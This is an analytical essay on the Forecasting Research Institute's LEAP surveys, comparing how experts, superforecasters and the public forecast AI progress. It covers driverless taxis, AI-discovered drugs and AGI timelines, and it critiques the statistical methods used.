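Members of the public usually expect less from AI than experts do. In the first three waves, they predicted significantly less progress in 71% of the 68 comparisons that Murphy and colleagues made and significantly more in 21%. In the remaining 9%, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The question about scientific papers is typical. The median member of the public expected AI to feature in 20% of papers in physics and materials science and 24% in medicine, while the experts expected 25% to 30%. Scientists and policy researchers on the panel may have seen colleagues take up AI in a way that most people have not.

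By contrast, the public's answers on AI's weaknesses, taken literally, were more optimistic than the experts' about solving the hardest problems. For each of the seven weaknesses, the median member of the public expected between 25% and 35% of experts to call it serious in 2030. The experts expected about half to call embodiment and the ability to generalize serious weaknesses, and slightly more to say this of metacognition. But the public's figures barely varied between weaknesses, while the experts' ranged from 20% to 55%. Many members of the public may have had no clear view of the separate problems and given a similar number each time.

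The public also expected tiny companies worth $10 billion slightly sooner than the experts did, putting an even chance on there being three such companies by the end of 2031 instead of 2032. The two groups gave similar answers on electricity.

In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be good or bad. Among experts, 57.5% expected a somewhat or very positive impact, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. The groups disagreed most about whether AI would help people think. Most experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems (72.7%) and making difficult decisions (58.3%), compared with 48.6% and 36.9% of the public. Among the public, 39% thought people would become worse at making decisions.

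Personal relationships were an exception. About two-thirds of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. This makes the experts' forecast that 30% of adults will turn to AI for company every day by 2040 more worrying.

Superforecasters were the most likely to expect a positive impact overall, and they also gave the highest probability of a deadly or very costly AI event by 2050. The public was the least hopeful about AI's overall impact but thought such an event much less likely than the other groups did. Both combinations are consistent, since a person can expect AI to bring large benefits along with an occasional disaster, or to make daily life slightly worse without causing one.

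## Where experts and superforecasters differ

On most questions in the first three waves, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on the same 68 forecasts they had used to compare experts with the public. The groups were statistically indistinguishable in 47 forecasts (69%), while superforecasters expected less progress in 18 (26%) and more in 3 (4%). The average Cliff's delta was 9.8%, so a random expert would expect more progress than a random superforecaster about 55% of the time. AI experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament.

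Two questions strongly affect these totals. Superforecasters gave significantly lower forecasts for driverless taxis at both dates and all three percentiles, and these make up six of the 18 cases where they expected less. The three cases where they expected more are the three percentiles of one forecast, on AI-discovered drugs in 2040. If the 9.8% is a simple average of the 68 deltas, the taxi question accounts for a third of it, and the deltas for the other 62 forecasts average about 7%.

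### Driverless taxis

FRI asked what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in cars that drive themselves without human help, even if only in certain places or conditions. It estimated the share at 0.27% in late 2024. The median expert expected 7% in 2027 and 20% in 2030. The median superforecaster expected 2% and 8%, also below the public's 5% and 12%.

The table gives each group's median answer for each percentile, both for taxis and for the drug question, where superforecasters were the optimists.

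| Forecast | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis in 2030, experts | 8% | 20% | 35% |
| Taxis in 2030, superforecasters | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| Taxis in 2030, public | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| Drugs in 2040, experts | 10% | 25% | 43% |
| Drugs in 2040, superforecasters | 21% | 45% | 80% |
| Drugs in 2040, public | 10% | 15% | 23% |

The typical expert saw a 25% chance that the taxi share would be at or below 8%, the superforecasters' central forecast, and the typical superforecaster saw a 25% chance that it would reach 20%, the experts' central forecast. So neither group thought the other's forecast far-fetched. The delta for 2030 is 0.37, which means the expert gives the higher figure in about 68% of expert-superforecaster pairs. For 2027, the delta is 0.45, or about 72% of pairs.

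The experts' forecast of 20% by the end of 2030 requires the share to roughly double every year, while the superforecasters' forecast of 8% requires it to grow by about 76% a year. Most of the disagreement is about the years before 2027, when the experts' forecast requires the share to triple annually and the superforecasters' requires it to double. After that, the superforecasters' figures imply faster growth than the experts' (59% a year compared with 42%), though from a much lower base.

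In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, explains that he assumed the share would double every year, which gave him 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. Murphy and colleagues quote a panelist with a high forecast who extended the planned growth of Waymo's fleet and got 1.4% at the start of 2028 and 18% three years later. The panelist then adjusted for Tesla, which might deploy five times as many cars.

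Both calculations come close to the experts' forecast for 2030, but both fall far below 7% in 2027. An expert who gave that figure must have expected more than continued doubling by Waymo, perhaps growth from Tesla or a repeat of the year to March 2025, when Waymo grew about 8.5-fold by one panelist's estimate.

The superforecasters' 8% could come from the same doubling with a one-year pause. Mayland pointed out that a single year without growth makes a big difference to an exponential forecast. It would cut his 2030 figure from 17.3% to 8.6%. He thought an accident followed by a regulatory backlash could cause such a pause. If his forecast turned out to be too low, he expected the reason to be light regulation combined with Elon Musk turning a large number of existing cars into driverless taxis.

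When asked why his 2027 forecast was so far below the experts', Mayland speculated that he had given more weight to regulation and physical obstacles, while others had assumed that fast progress in AI would bring fast progress on the roads.

The panel's written reasons fit this account. Forecasters with low estimates wrote that engineers have to adapt the technology to each city, that the companies had started in places with little snow, and that a Waymo ride cost 30% to 40% more than an Uber or Lyft. They also expected drivers and unions to resist. Forecasters with high estimates thought the hard technical problems were mostly solved, and that more cars on the road would produce more data, which would make the cars safer.

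However, Murphy and colleagues sort these reasons by the size of the forecast rather than by group, so we can't tell how many superforecasters made each argument. Mayland also isn't a typical superforecaster, since his forecast for 2030 is more than twice the superforecasters' median and close to the experts' median.

### AI-discovered drugs

For each target year, FRI asked what share of sales of drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration in the preceding year would come from drugs discovered with AI. The two groups' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 did not differ significantly. For 2040, the median superforecaster expected 45% and the median expert 25%. A randomly chosen superforecaster gave a higher figure than a randomly chosen expert about 61% of the time. Superforecasters disagreed widely with each other, with the middle half of their central forecasts ranging from 15% to 70%.

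The forecast depends heavily on how long a drug takes to reach the market. One forecaster with a low estimate reasoned that AI had discovered 9% of the drugs now entering clinical trials and that trials and approval take about ten years, so the share of approvals a decade from now should be slightly above 9%. This is a good argument for a low figure in 2035 but a weaker one for 2040, because drugs approved around 2040 will enter trials in about 2030, which leaves five more years for AI's share of new candidates to grow.

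High forecasters expected AI to be a standard tool of drug discovery by 2040. If every company uses it, most new drugs might qualify as AI-discovered whether or not AI has made them better. FRI's definition requires significant use of AI in a process that probably would not have happened without capabilities developed after 2022. Some high forecasters still assumed that earlier machine learning would count, and low forecasters asked whether simple statistical methods would, so two people with the same view of AI could give very different answers.

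Mayland says he starts by looking for "almost legalistic" details in a question's wording. If other superforecasters do the same, they may have read the definition more carefully than the experts did. This wouldn't necessarily raise their forecasts, because a careful reader would notice both that routine use might count, which favors a higher forecast, and that older methods do not, which favors a lower one.

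A few successful drugs often bring in most of the money, so a single AI-discovered blockbuster could give AI a high share of sales in a year when it discovered few of the new drugs. Some forecasters who predicted a low share instead expected AI to produce mainly low-selling treatments for rare diseases.

Mayland's battery suggests a possible explanation for both the taxi and drug results: superforecasters expect slow change at first and more later. His forecasts for AI's role in solving a Millennium Prize Problem follow that pattern, at 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. But superforecasters as a group do not show it consistently. According to LEAP's Wave 2 report, they expected AI to use 10% of US electricity in 2040, compared with the experts' 12%, and in Wave 1 they also expected AI to matter less to society by that year than the experts did. The drug result probably has more to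 do with drugs, or with the definition, than with general optimism about 2040.

The drug result is also less certain than the taxi result. The *p*-value for taxis was below 0.001 at every date and percentile. For the central drug forecast it was below 0.01, which would be convincing if FRI had tested only that forecast. But the 68 forecasts cover 30 combinations of question and date. With 30 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.01 would be about 26%.

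### Does "indistinguishable" mean agreement?

Murphy and colleagues sometimes count two groups as indistinguishable even though the gap between them is larger than one they count as a difference. In the 75th-percentile forecasts for AI-discovered drugs in 2027, the delta between experts and superforecasters was 0.14, with a *p*-value of 0.09, so the two groups count as indistinguishable. The delta between experts and the public was smaller, at 0.093, but it counts as a difference because its *p*-value was 0.018. The *p*-value was lower because 1,022 members of the public answered that wave's survey, compared with only 58 superforecasters.

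If two groups of *m* and *n* people hold the same views and ties are rare, chance alone will make delta vary around zero with a standard deviation of about

√[(*m* + *n* + 1) / (3*mn*)].

For 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, the standard deviation of delta is 0.083. A result is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, so delta has to be above 0.16 or below -0.16. The table gives the same calculation for other groups in Wave 2.

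| Groups compared | People | Smallest significant delta | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and the public | 277 and 1,022 | 0.08 | 54% |
| Experts and superforecasters | 277 and 58 | 0.16 | 58% |
| Economists and industry staff | 60 and 57 | 0.21 | 61% |

The average gap between experts and the public is also 0.16. If a gap of that size existed between experts and superforecasters, the test would miss it about half the time. This partly explains why superforecasters were indistinguishable from experts on 69% of forecasts, while the public was indistinguishable from experts on only 9%.

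The average deltas are a fairer comparison, because a small sample makes delta less precise but does not push it toward zero. The average delta between experts and superforecasters is 0.098, about three-fifths of the average between experts and the public. Superforecasters are therefore closer to the experts than the public is, but the difference is much smaller than the one between 69% and 9%.

To show that two groups agree, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest gap they would consider unimportant, then check that the data rule out anything larger. For drugs in 2030, the central forecasts had a delta of only 0.037, but the rough 95% range runs from −0.13 to 0.20. At one end of that range, superforecasters would give the higher figure in 56% of pairs, and at the other, experts would do so in 60%. The data rule out a gap as large as the one on taxis, but not one as large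 as the average gap between experts and the public. FRI could publish this range with each comparison.

The 68 forecasts also contain less information than their number implies, because they come from 14 questions. Five questions, on advanced mathematics, drugs, electricity, work hours and companionship, account for 45 of the forecasts, since each has three percentiles for each of three dates. The two broadest questions, on the pace of AI progress and on AI's importance to society, account for one forecast each, and superforecasters gave lower answers than experts on both.

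Counting questions instead of forecasts barely changes the result, though. The groups disagreed on at least four of the 14 questions (29%), covering taxis, electricity, AI's importance and, for one date, drugs, compared with 31% of forecasts. So repetition does not seem to have distorted the overall result, but 14 questions are a small basis for a general claim about the two groups.

#### The same number for different reasons

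Individual forecasters can differ widely even when the group medians are nearly the same. Experts and superforecasters gave median probabilities of 20.4% and 20.5% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Mayland's forecast was 40%, almost twice as high. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the biggest influence on his forecast was a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland put the chance for 2027 at only 2% because the prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and its recognition.

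He guessed that others had either missed Hassabis's statement or given more weight to the rules. Two forecasters who disagreed about AI might both have answered 20%, one doubting that AI could do the mathematics and the other expecting a solution soon but thinking the prize committee would be slow.

Panelists also gave conflicting reasons for similar forecasts of company valuations in Wave 4, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. However, these disagreements occur across the whole panel and do not show that experts as a group reason differently from superforecasters. FRI has both groups' written reasons, so it could count how often each group uses a given argument.

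### The gap in later waves

The Forecasting Research Institute found that in Wave 4, as in earlier waves, experts usually expected more progress than superforecasters when the groups differed. Superforecasters gave a slightly lower forecast for very large data centers in 2030, but the difference was not significant. On the question about tiny companies worth $10 billion, their median date was the end of 2033, a year later than the experts'.

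Some superforecasters were less cautious than the median expert. A quarter of superforecasters expected the best AI system to reach at least 60% accuracy on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030, while the median expert expected 33%.

In the February 2026 wave on the economy, superforecasters again gave lower forecasts than experts. Their median forecast for annual US growth in 2050 was 2.5%, compared with 3% for experts. When FRI asked both groups to assume rapid AI progress by 2030, the gap widened, with medians of 3.4% for superforecasters and 5% for experts. Superforecasters also thought rapid progress was less likely, giving it a median probability of 15%, compared with 20% for experts.

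On some questions about when AI will reach a given level of skill, superforecasters instead gave earlier dates than experts. Their median date for the Wave 5 question about ForecastBench was two years earlier. In Wave 8, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' median date for AI that completes eight-hour coding tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts.

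Superforecasters may differ from experts because they expect AI to become capable sooner but the physical world and the economy to change more slowly. Taxis and electricity use depend on physical things such as fleets of cars and new power lines, and economic growth partly does too, while forecasting, coding and the non-physical work in Wave 8's definition of general intelligence don't. The drug forecast for 2040 fits this explanation less well, since drugs have to go through years of trials.

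Another possibility is that superforecasters have become more optimistic since 2025. The narrower gap on the one question FRI had repeated by Wave 8, about AI's importance by 2040, is some evidence for this. But superforecasters still gave slightly lower answers, so the gap has not reversed on any question FRI is known to have asked both times. The apparent reversal comes from new questions about different things. Asking about driverless taxis again would show whether the largest gap of 2025 remains.

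### Computer scientists, economists and the rest

Knowing an expert's profession would not help much in guessing their forecast. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of four groups (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts) on all 68 forecasts. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

The paper describes the 32 significant results as similar to what chance would produce. Chance would produce about 20 on average. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about one time in 100, but they are far from independent. If one profession differed from the other three on a question with nine forecasts, that question alone could produce 27 significant results. The 32 results are therefore compatible with no real differences between professions, or with real differences on one or two questions. Because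 the groups are small, the test would also often miss a modest difference.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that the result casts doubt on the common beliefs that economists tend to be skeptical about AI progress and that employees of AI companies tend to be optimistic. The evidence is better for economists than for company employees, but it mainly concerns what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. The 408 comparisons leave out the question about jobs, because neither a higher nor a lower number would clearly mean faster AI progress.

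Economists expect rapid AI progress to raise economic growth less than other experts do. In the February 2026 wave, economists, computer scientists, and a combined group of industry and policy experts all had a median forecast of 3% growth in 2050. Under rapid AI progress, the median rose to 4% among economists, 5.5% among computer scientists, and 6% among industry and policy experts. A quarter of the industry and policy experts expected growth above 11% in that case, while a quarter of economists expected growth above 5.6%. Yet the economists gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, higher than the computer scientists' 15%, so they seem more skeptical about growth than about AI.

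The finding is much weaker evidence about people who work at the leading AI companies. Murphy and colleagues compare professions rather than employers, and only about a quarter of the industry experts work for one of the five leading AI companies. The others include staff of AI startups and researchers whom FRI first found through computer science papers.

Suppose those lab employees were much more optimistic than economists, giving the higher forecast in 70% of pairs (a delta of 0.4), while the rest of the industry group answered as economists do. The delta for the whole industry group would be only about 0.1. With 57 industry staff and 60 economists, as in Wave 2, the test would detect a gap of that size about one time in six.

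FRI could compare lab staff directly with all the other experts. Fewer than 30 people from top labs answered Wave 1, so delta would have to exceed about 0.23 to be significant. The comparison could not detect a slight difference, but it would probably detect one as large as the gap between experts and superforecasters on driverless taxis.

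## When the panel expects artificial general intelligence

Forecasters disagree about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive partly because they disagree about what it is. In Wave 8 (April 20 to May 11, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute therefore gave panelists a definition. It asked them how likely it is that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that will happen if it does.

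### What counts as AGI

FRI defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. First, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. Second, running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The word "every" makes the first condition very demanding. A system that beat excellent accountants, lawyers and programmers would still fail if it couldn't also do the work of an excellent school principal. If there were 300 such occupations, and a system had an independent 99% chance of meeting the standard in each, it would have only a 5% chance of meeting it in all of them. The chances aren't actually independent, since a system that is good at law will probably be good at accounting too, but the hardest occupation still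 determines when the condition is met.

Other parts of the definition are more lenient. The system can fail at one task in ten in each job. FRI also fixed the human standard at 2025 levels, so it won't rise if professionals get better at their work by using AI. And a system that costs five times as much as a person still qualifies, so AGI could exist for some time before most employers had a reason to buy it, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive is not a forecast of when mass unemployment will.

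The vote probably adds a delay, because nobody tests AI systems on every kind of office job, and a cautious panelist could reasonably wait for evidence from the last few occupations. FRI plans to run LEAP until at least mid-2028, so a vote in 2050 might need a new panel.

In the introduction to FRI's post on the wave, a footnote to the words "AGI timelines" defines the date differently, as the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher human standard than the main one, but it doesn't require the system to succeed in every occupation and includes no cost limit or vote. The results most likely use the main definition, because FRI presents them directly after it. FRI doesn't explain the footnote, which could be a loose summary or a leftover from an earlier draft.

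### A 40% chance by 2050

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, expects it in 2047.

It would be easy to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050," but that leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive before 2100 at all. The overall chance by 2050 is

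0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. So the typical expert thinks the panel probably won't have recognized AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is halfway between the experts' conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date around 2057. The superforecasters' overall chance is also only 40% by their median year, 2047, so it must reach 50% after that.

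The experts' answers happen to divide the future into five equally likely outcomes. The last column below shows the yearly chance of AGI arriving that each figure implies, if it hasn't arrived by the start of the period.

| When the panel first agrees that AGI exists | Overall chance | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% | 1.6% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 20% | 2.6% |
| 2051 to 2065 | 20% | 2.7% |
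| 2066 to 2099 | 20% | 2.0% |
| Not before 2100 | 20% | – |

The yearly chance stays between about 1.5% and 3% throughout, as if AGI depended on a discovery that might come at any time. Someone who extrapolated a steady trend in AI's abilities would expect AGI around the date the trend reached the required level, and would give much lower chances to dates far from it. But the typical expert may be unsure which trend to trust, which would also spread the probability over many decades.

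These figures are approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Three invented experts show how much this can matter.

| Invented expert | Chance before 2100 | If so, chance by 2050 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Second | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Third | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **28.5%** |

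Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, well above the true median of 28.5%. The two would be equal if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions, with those who thought AGI most likely also expecting it soonest. Real experts probably come fairly close to that pattern, so 40% is a reasonable estimate. FRI could publish the exact figure by multiplying each expert's two answers and taking the median of the results.

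### The rapid scenario and the obstacles to AGI

In Wave 8, FRI also asked when its rapid-progress scenario would arrive and which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its post on the wave doesn't include results for either question.

Earlier forecasts for the rapid-progress scenario are hard to reconcile with the AGI dates. In February 2026, the median expert gave the scenario a 20% chance by 2030, the same chance that the Wave 8 answers imply for AGI by 2039. Yet the scenario requires more than AGI does. The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes it as AI that can match or surpass the best humans in both cognitive and physical tasks, so it includes physical work, such as plumbing, that the AGI question leaves out. Its cost limit is also stricter, at no more than a professional's pay. A world that fully met the description would almost certainly have AGI, so the scenario should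 be less likely by 2030 than AGI is by 2039.

The wording may explain the mismatch. In Wave 1, FRI asked which of three scenarios would be the *best match*, so a world slightly closer to the rapid description than to the moderate one would count as rapid. If panelists still thought of the scenario that way in February, a 20% chance of rapid progress is a much weaker claim than a 20% chance of AGI. Some panelists may also expect their colleagues to take years to accept that AGI exists.

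The reasons panelists wrote in 2025 suggest what they think could hasten or delay AGI. Optimists expected AI to speed up its own development. Metacognition (recognizing what one doesn't know) was one likely obstacle, and it topped the panel's list of weaknesses for 2030. Physical skill worried the panel almost as much, but it matters less here because the AGI question covers only non-physical work.

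One expert quoted by Murphy and colleagues thought that major systems take longer than four or five years to change radically, and that even unexpectedly fast advances in AI would run into unforeseen barriers. Paraphrasing an old saying, the expert wrote, "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it." This is a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly transform hospitals or law firms, but a weaker reason to doubt that AGI as FRI defines it will arrive soon, because a system could qualify without anyone reorganizing their workplace around it. Unforeseen barriers could still delay AGI if they come from parts of a job that outsiders don't notice.

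Panelists also drew opposite conclusions from the same history. One thought that progress since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the last three years "qualitatively immense" and thought the next five could bring highly autonomous systems.

### What company leaders predict

Murphy and colleagues collected predictions by the heads of AI companies, most of which put human-level or superhuman AI within a few years.

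| Source | Date | What AI will do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | Surpass any single human's intelligence ("increasingly likely") | End of 2025 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | Surpass all humans combined (about 100% likely) | 2030 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | Reach AGI ("probably") | January 2029, the end of President Trump's term |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Equal Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | 2027 |
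| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Show all human cognitive capabilities ("maybe") | 2030 to 2035 |

Hassabis was the most cautious of them, but he has brought his date forward several times. In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was two to three years away, or late 2028 to late 2029. The later end of his range has moved from 2035 to 2029 in about 14 months.

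澎湃新闻 attributes the latest change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. The company planned to begin its first human trials by the end of 2026. Its progress is weak evidence about AGI, because a system that predicts how molecules bind may be useless for anything else.

### How much of the gap is about definitions?

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare the leaders' claims directly with LEAP's questions. Anthropic's claim is the clearest example. A system could equal Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines but be worse than a good project manager at keeping a project on schedule. It would then meet Anthropic's description but not FRI's. Altman's statement, as quoted in the paper, doesn't define AGI, so he and a LEAP expert could give very different dates while expecting the same progress.

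Differing definitions don't explain the gap with Hassabis as easily, because his standard is in some ways higher than FRI's. He requires the full range of human cognition, including original thought, and dismisses high scores on fixed benchmarks as improvements at narrow tasks, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. His proposed test is to give an AI only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and see whether it could derive Einstein's 1905 discoveries without hints. Very few professionals at the 90th percentile could do that. Others in the industry use the term more loosely.

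Unlike Hassabis's definition, FRI's requires that someone sell the system at an acceptable price and that a majority of the panel be convinced. If Hassabis is right about 2029, the first commercial version takes two more years, and the panel takes another five to agree, the vote would come in 2036. The typical expert gives that vote only about a 20% chance of happening by 2039, so even after generous allowances for the different definitions, experts and Hassabis disagree about how fast AI will improve.

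#### The case for the leaders' dates

The best argument for trusting the leaders is that their forecasts have been closer to recent progress than almost anyone else's. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), by a LEAP panelist, compares various forecasts with 18 months of events. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had overestimated it slightly. Todd estimates that a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

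If the same rule held over longer periods, which is very uncertain, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. Even the end of this range is before 2039.

Mathematics is the most striking example of AI progressing faster than experts forecast. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. LEAP's experts had been much less pessimistic, but most still thought a solution by 2030 was unlikely, giving it a median chance of about 20%.

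Leaders also see systems that their companies haven't released. Few LEAP experts have that access, and some of those with it skip the questions on which they have inside information.

The leaders' dates would be more plausible still if AI is starting to accelerate AI research. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts think superintelligent AI could for this reason arrive as soon as 2027. On that view, the past decade is a poor guide to the next, and a nearly constant chance of AGI per year makes little sense. The Wave 8 survey closed in May, before Hassabis shortened his forecast to two to three years and the breakthrough in mathematics occurred. Panelists might well give earlier dates now, but the highlights that the Forecasting Research Institute published from Wave 10, in June and July, include no new AGI forecast.

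#### The case for the panel's dates

The panel's strongest argument is that success in mathematics and programming is weak evidence of how well AI will do the *hardest* office job. A computer can check a proof or run a program, which makes it easier to train AI systems and to see when they have failed. It takes longer to check whether a negotiator kept a client's trust or a manager hired the right person. If AI improves more slowly at such work, it could be far ahead of any human in mathematics by 2030 and still not meet FRI's definition in 2045.

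Economic evidence also somewhat supports the panel's caution. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters expected. If AI were already close to outperforming excellent professionals in nearly every office job, some effect on employment would probably be visible, although firms can take years to adopt a new technology.

Company leaders have been wrong before, too. One panelist complained that Musk had been talking about self-driving cars "for ages" and that the results had always fallen short of his claims. Musk also predicted that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025, but no system could do so in every field by then. Leaders who need to attract investors and staff also have a reason to make AGI sound close, although this doesn't show that any particular forecast is wrong.

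FRI could measure how much of the disagreement comes from the word "every" by asking when AI will meet its standard in half of all non-physical occupations, and then in 90% of them. If the median expert answered 2032 for half, the panel would be much closer to Hassabis than its date of 2050 suggests, and they would disagree only about a few jobs that are hard for AI. An answer of 2045 would mean that they disagree about nearly all office work.

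## How forecasts changed between rounds

FRI asked for AGI dates in only one of its first ten waves, so its surveys can't show whether panelists have moved those dates earlier. It is known to have repeated only one question, about how much AI will matter to society by 2040. Experts and superforecasters both raised their answers a little between summer 2025 and spring 2026, though new evidence about AI is only one possible reason.

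### What a panel adds

Two separate surveys can show that an average has risen, but not whether anyone changed their mind. They can also miss changes that cancel out, such as when half of a group raises its forecasts by one level and the other half lowers its forecasts by one.

Following the same people also gives a more precise estimate of the average change. Someone who tends to give high forecasts will probably do so both times, and that tendency drops out when researchers subtract one answer from the other. If answers have a variance of *σ*² across people at each date, and people's two answers have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the individual changes is

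2*σ*²(1 − *r*).

With two separate samples, *r* is zero. If *r* is 0.6, a panel needs only 40% as many people in each round to be equally precise.

The disadvantage of surveying the same people repeatedly is that answering the surveys can change them. By Wave 8, regular panelists had read FRI's background data and written reasons for dozens of forecasts, so they had probably thought more about AI's future than colleagues who had declined to join.

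### The only repeat so far

Murphy and colleagues planned to start repeating questions in the panel's second year, to see how views changed in each group and in individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began slightly early, with Wave 8, which opened about ten months after the launch. FRI doesn't mention another repeated question in its posts on Waves 9 and 10.

The title of the Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 8 post refers to experts and superforecasters updating their "timelines," which is a little misleading because the questions about when AGI and eight-hour coding tasks would arrive were new. The repeated question asks how large AI's impact will be by a fixed year. An expert might give a higher answer because they now expect AI to matter as much as electricity by 2038 instead of 2045, or because they expect a bigger impact on the same schedule.

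FRI has also asked about its scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 several more times, but never with the original question. In Wave 1, the median expert predicted that 20% of the panel would later vote for this scenario. In February 2026, the median expert gave it a 20% probability. Because these figures measure different things, the match doesn't show that experts' views stayed the same.

### The Technological Richter Scale

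The repeated question uses a scale that the forecaster and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Panelists give the probability that each of the scale's six levels will describe AI's impact by 2040, with the probabilities adding up to 100%.

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Less than a technology of the year | – |
| 6 | Technology of the year | VCR |
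| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Printing press, Industrial Revolution, agriculture |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

FRI reduces each person's six probabilities to one number, the expected level, which is the average of the levels weighted by the probabilities that person assigned to them. The example below shows an invented panelist's answers.

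| Level | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Expected level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 35% | 20% | 5% | 7.70 |
| Wave 8 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 7.95 |

For Wave 1, the calculation is

(5 × 0.05) + (6 × 0.10) + (7 × 0.25) + (8 × 0.35) + (9 × 0.20) + (10 × 0.05) = 7.70.

Moving one percentage point of probability up one level raises the expected level by 0.01. A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 points up one level or 10 points up two levels.

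The expected level doesn't show how a forecast is spread across the levels. Someone who is certain of Level 8 has the same expected level as someone who sees an even chance of Level 6 and Level 10, though the second person expects AI to be either comparable to the VCR or the start of a new epoch. The steps between levels are also far from equal. A technology of the millennium should be about ten times as rare as a technology of the century, but a move from Level 8 to Level 9 raises the expected level by no more than a move from Level 5 to Level 6.

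### What changed

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who completed both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters. It doesn't report how many members of the public this group included.

| Average expected level | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

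The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

Averaged over everyone who answered each wave, the experts' probability of Level 8 or above rose from 63% in Wave 1 to 70% in Wave 8, and their probability of Level 9 or above rose from 32% to 35%. The increase was larger for Level 8 or above, although FRI describes the change as a move toward a technology of the millennium. In Wave 8, experts still thought Level 8 the most likely, at 35%, with 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

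FRI also counted how many matched people thought each level most likely. Between Wave 1 and Wave 8, the share of experts who chose Level 8 rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from Level 7, at 38%, to Level 8, at 43%.

These shifts sound larger than the change in the averages because a small revision can change which level a panelist thinks is most likely. A panelist who gave 34% to Level 7 and 33% to Level 8 would switch to Level 8 by moving one percentage point from Level 7 to Level 8. The experts' figure also doesn't show how many moved up from Level 7 and how many moved down from Level 9.

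FRI reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. It isn't clear whether "participants" includes the public, but it may well. If individual changes followed a bell curve with this split, the average rise would be about 0.08 levels, close to the public's figure. The 264 experts and superforecasters together rose by roughly 0.24 levels on average, which would correspond to about 20% rising and 8% falling by more than one level.

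### Noise and regression toward the mean

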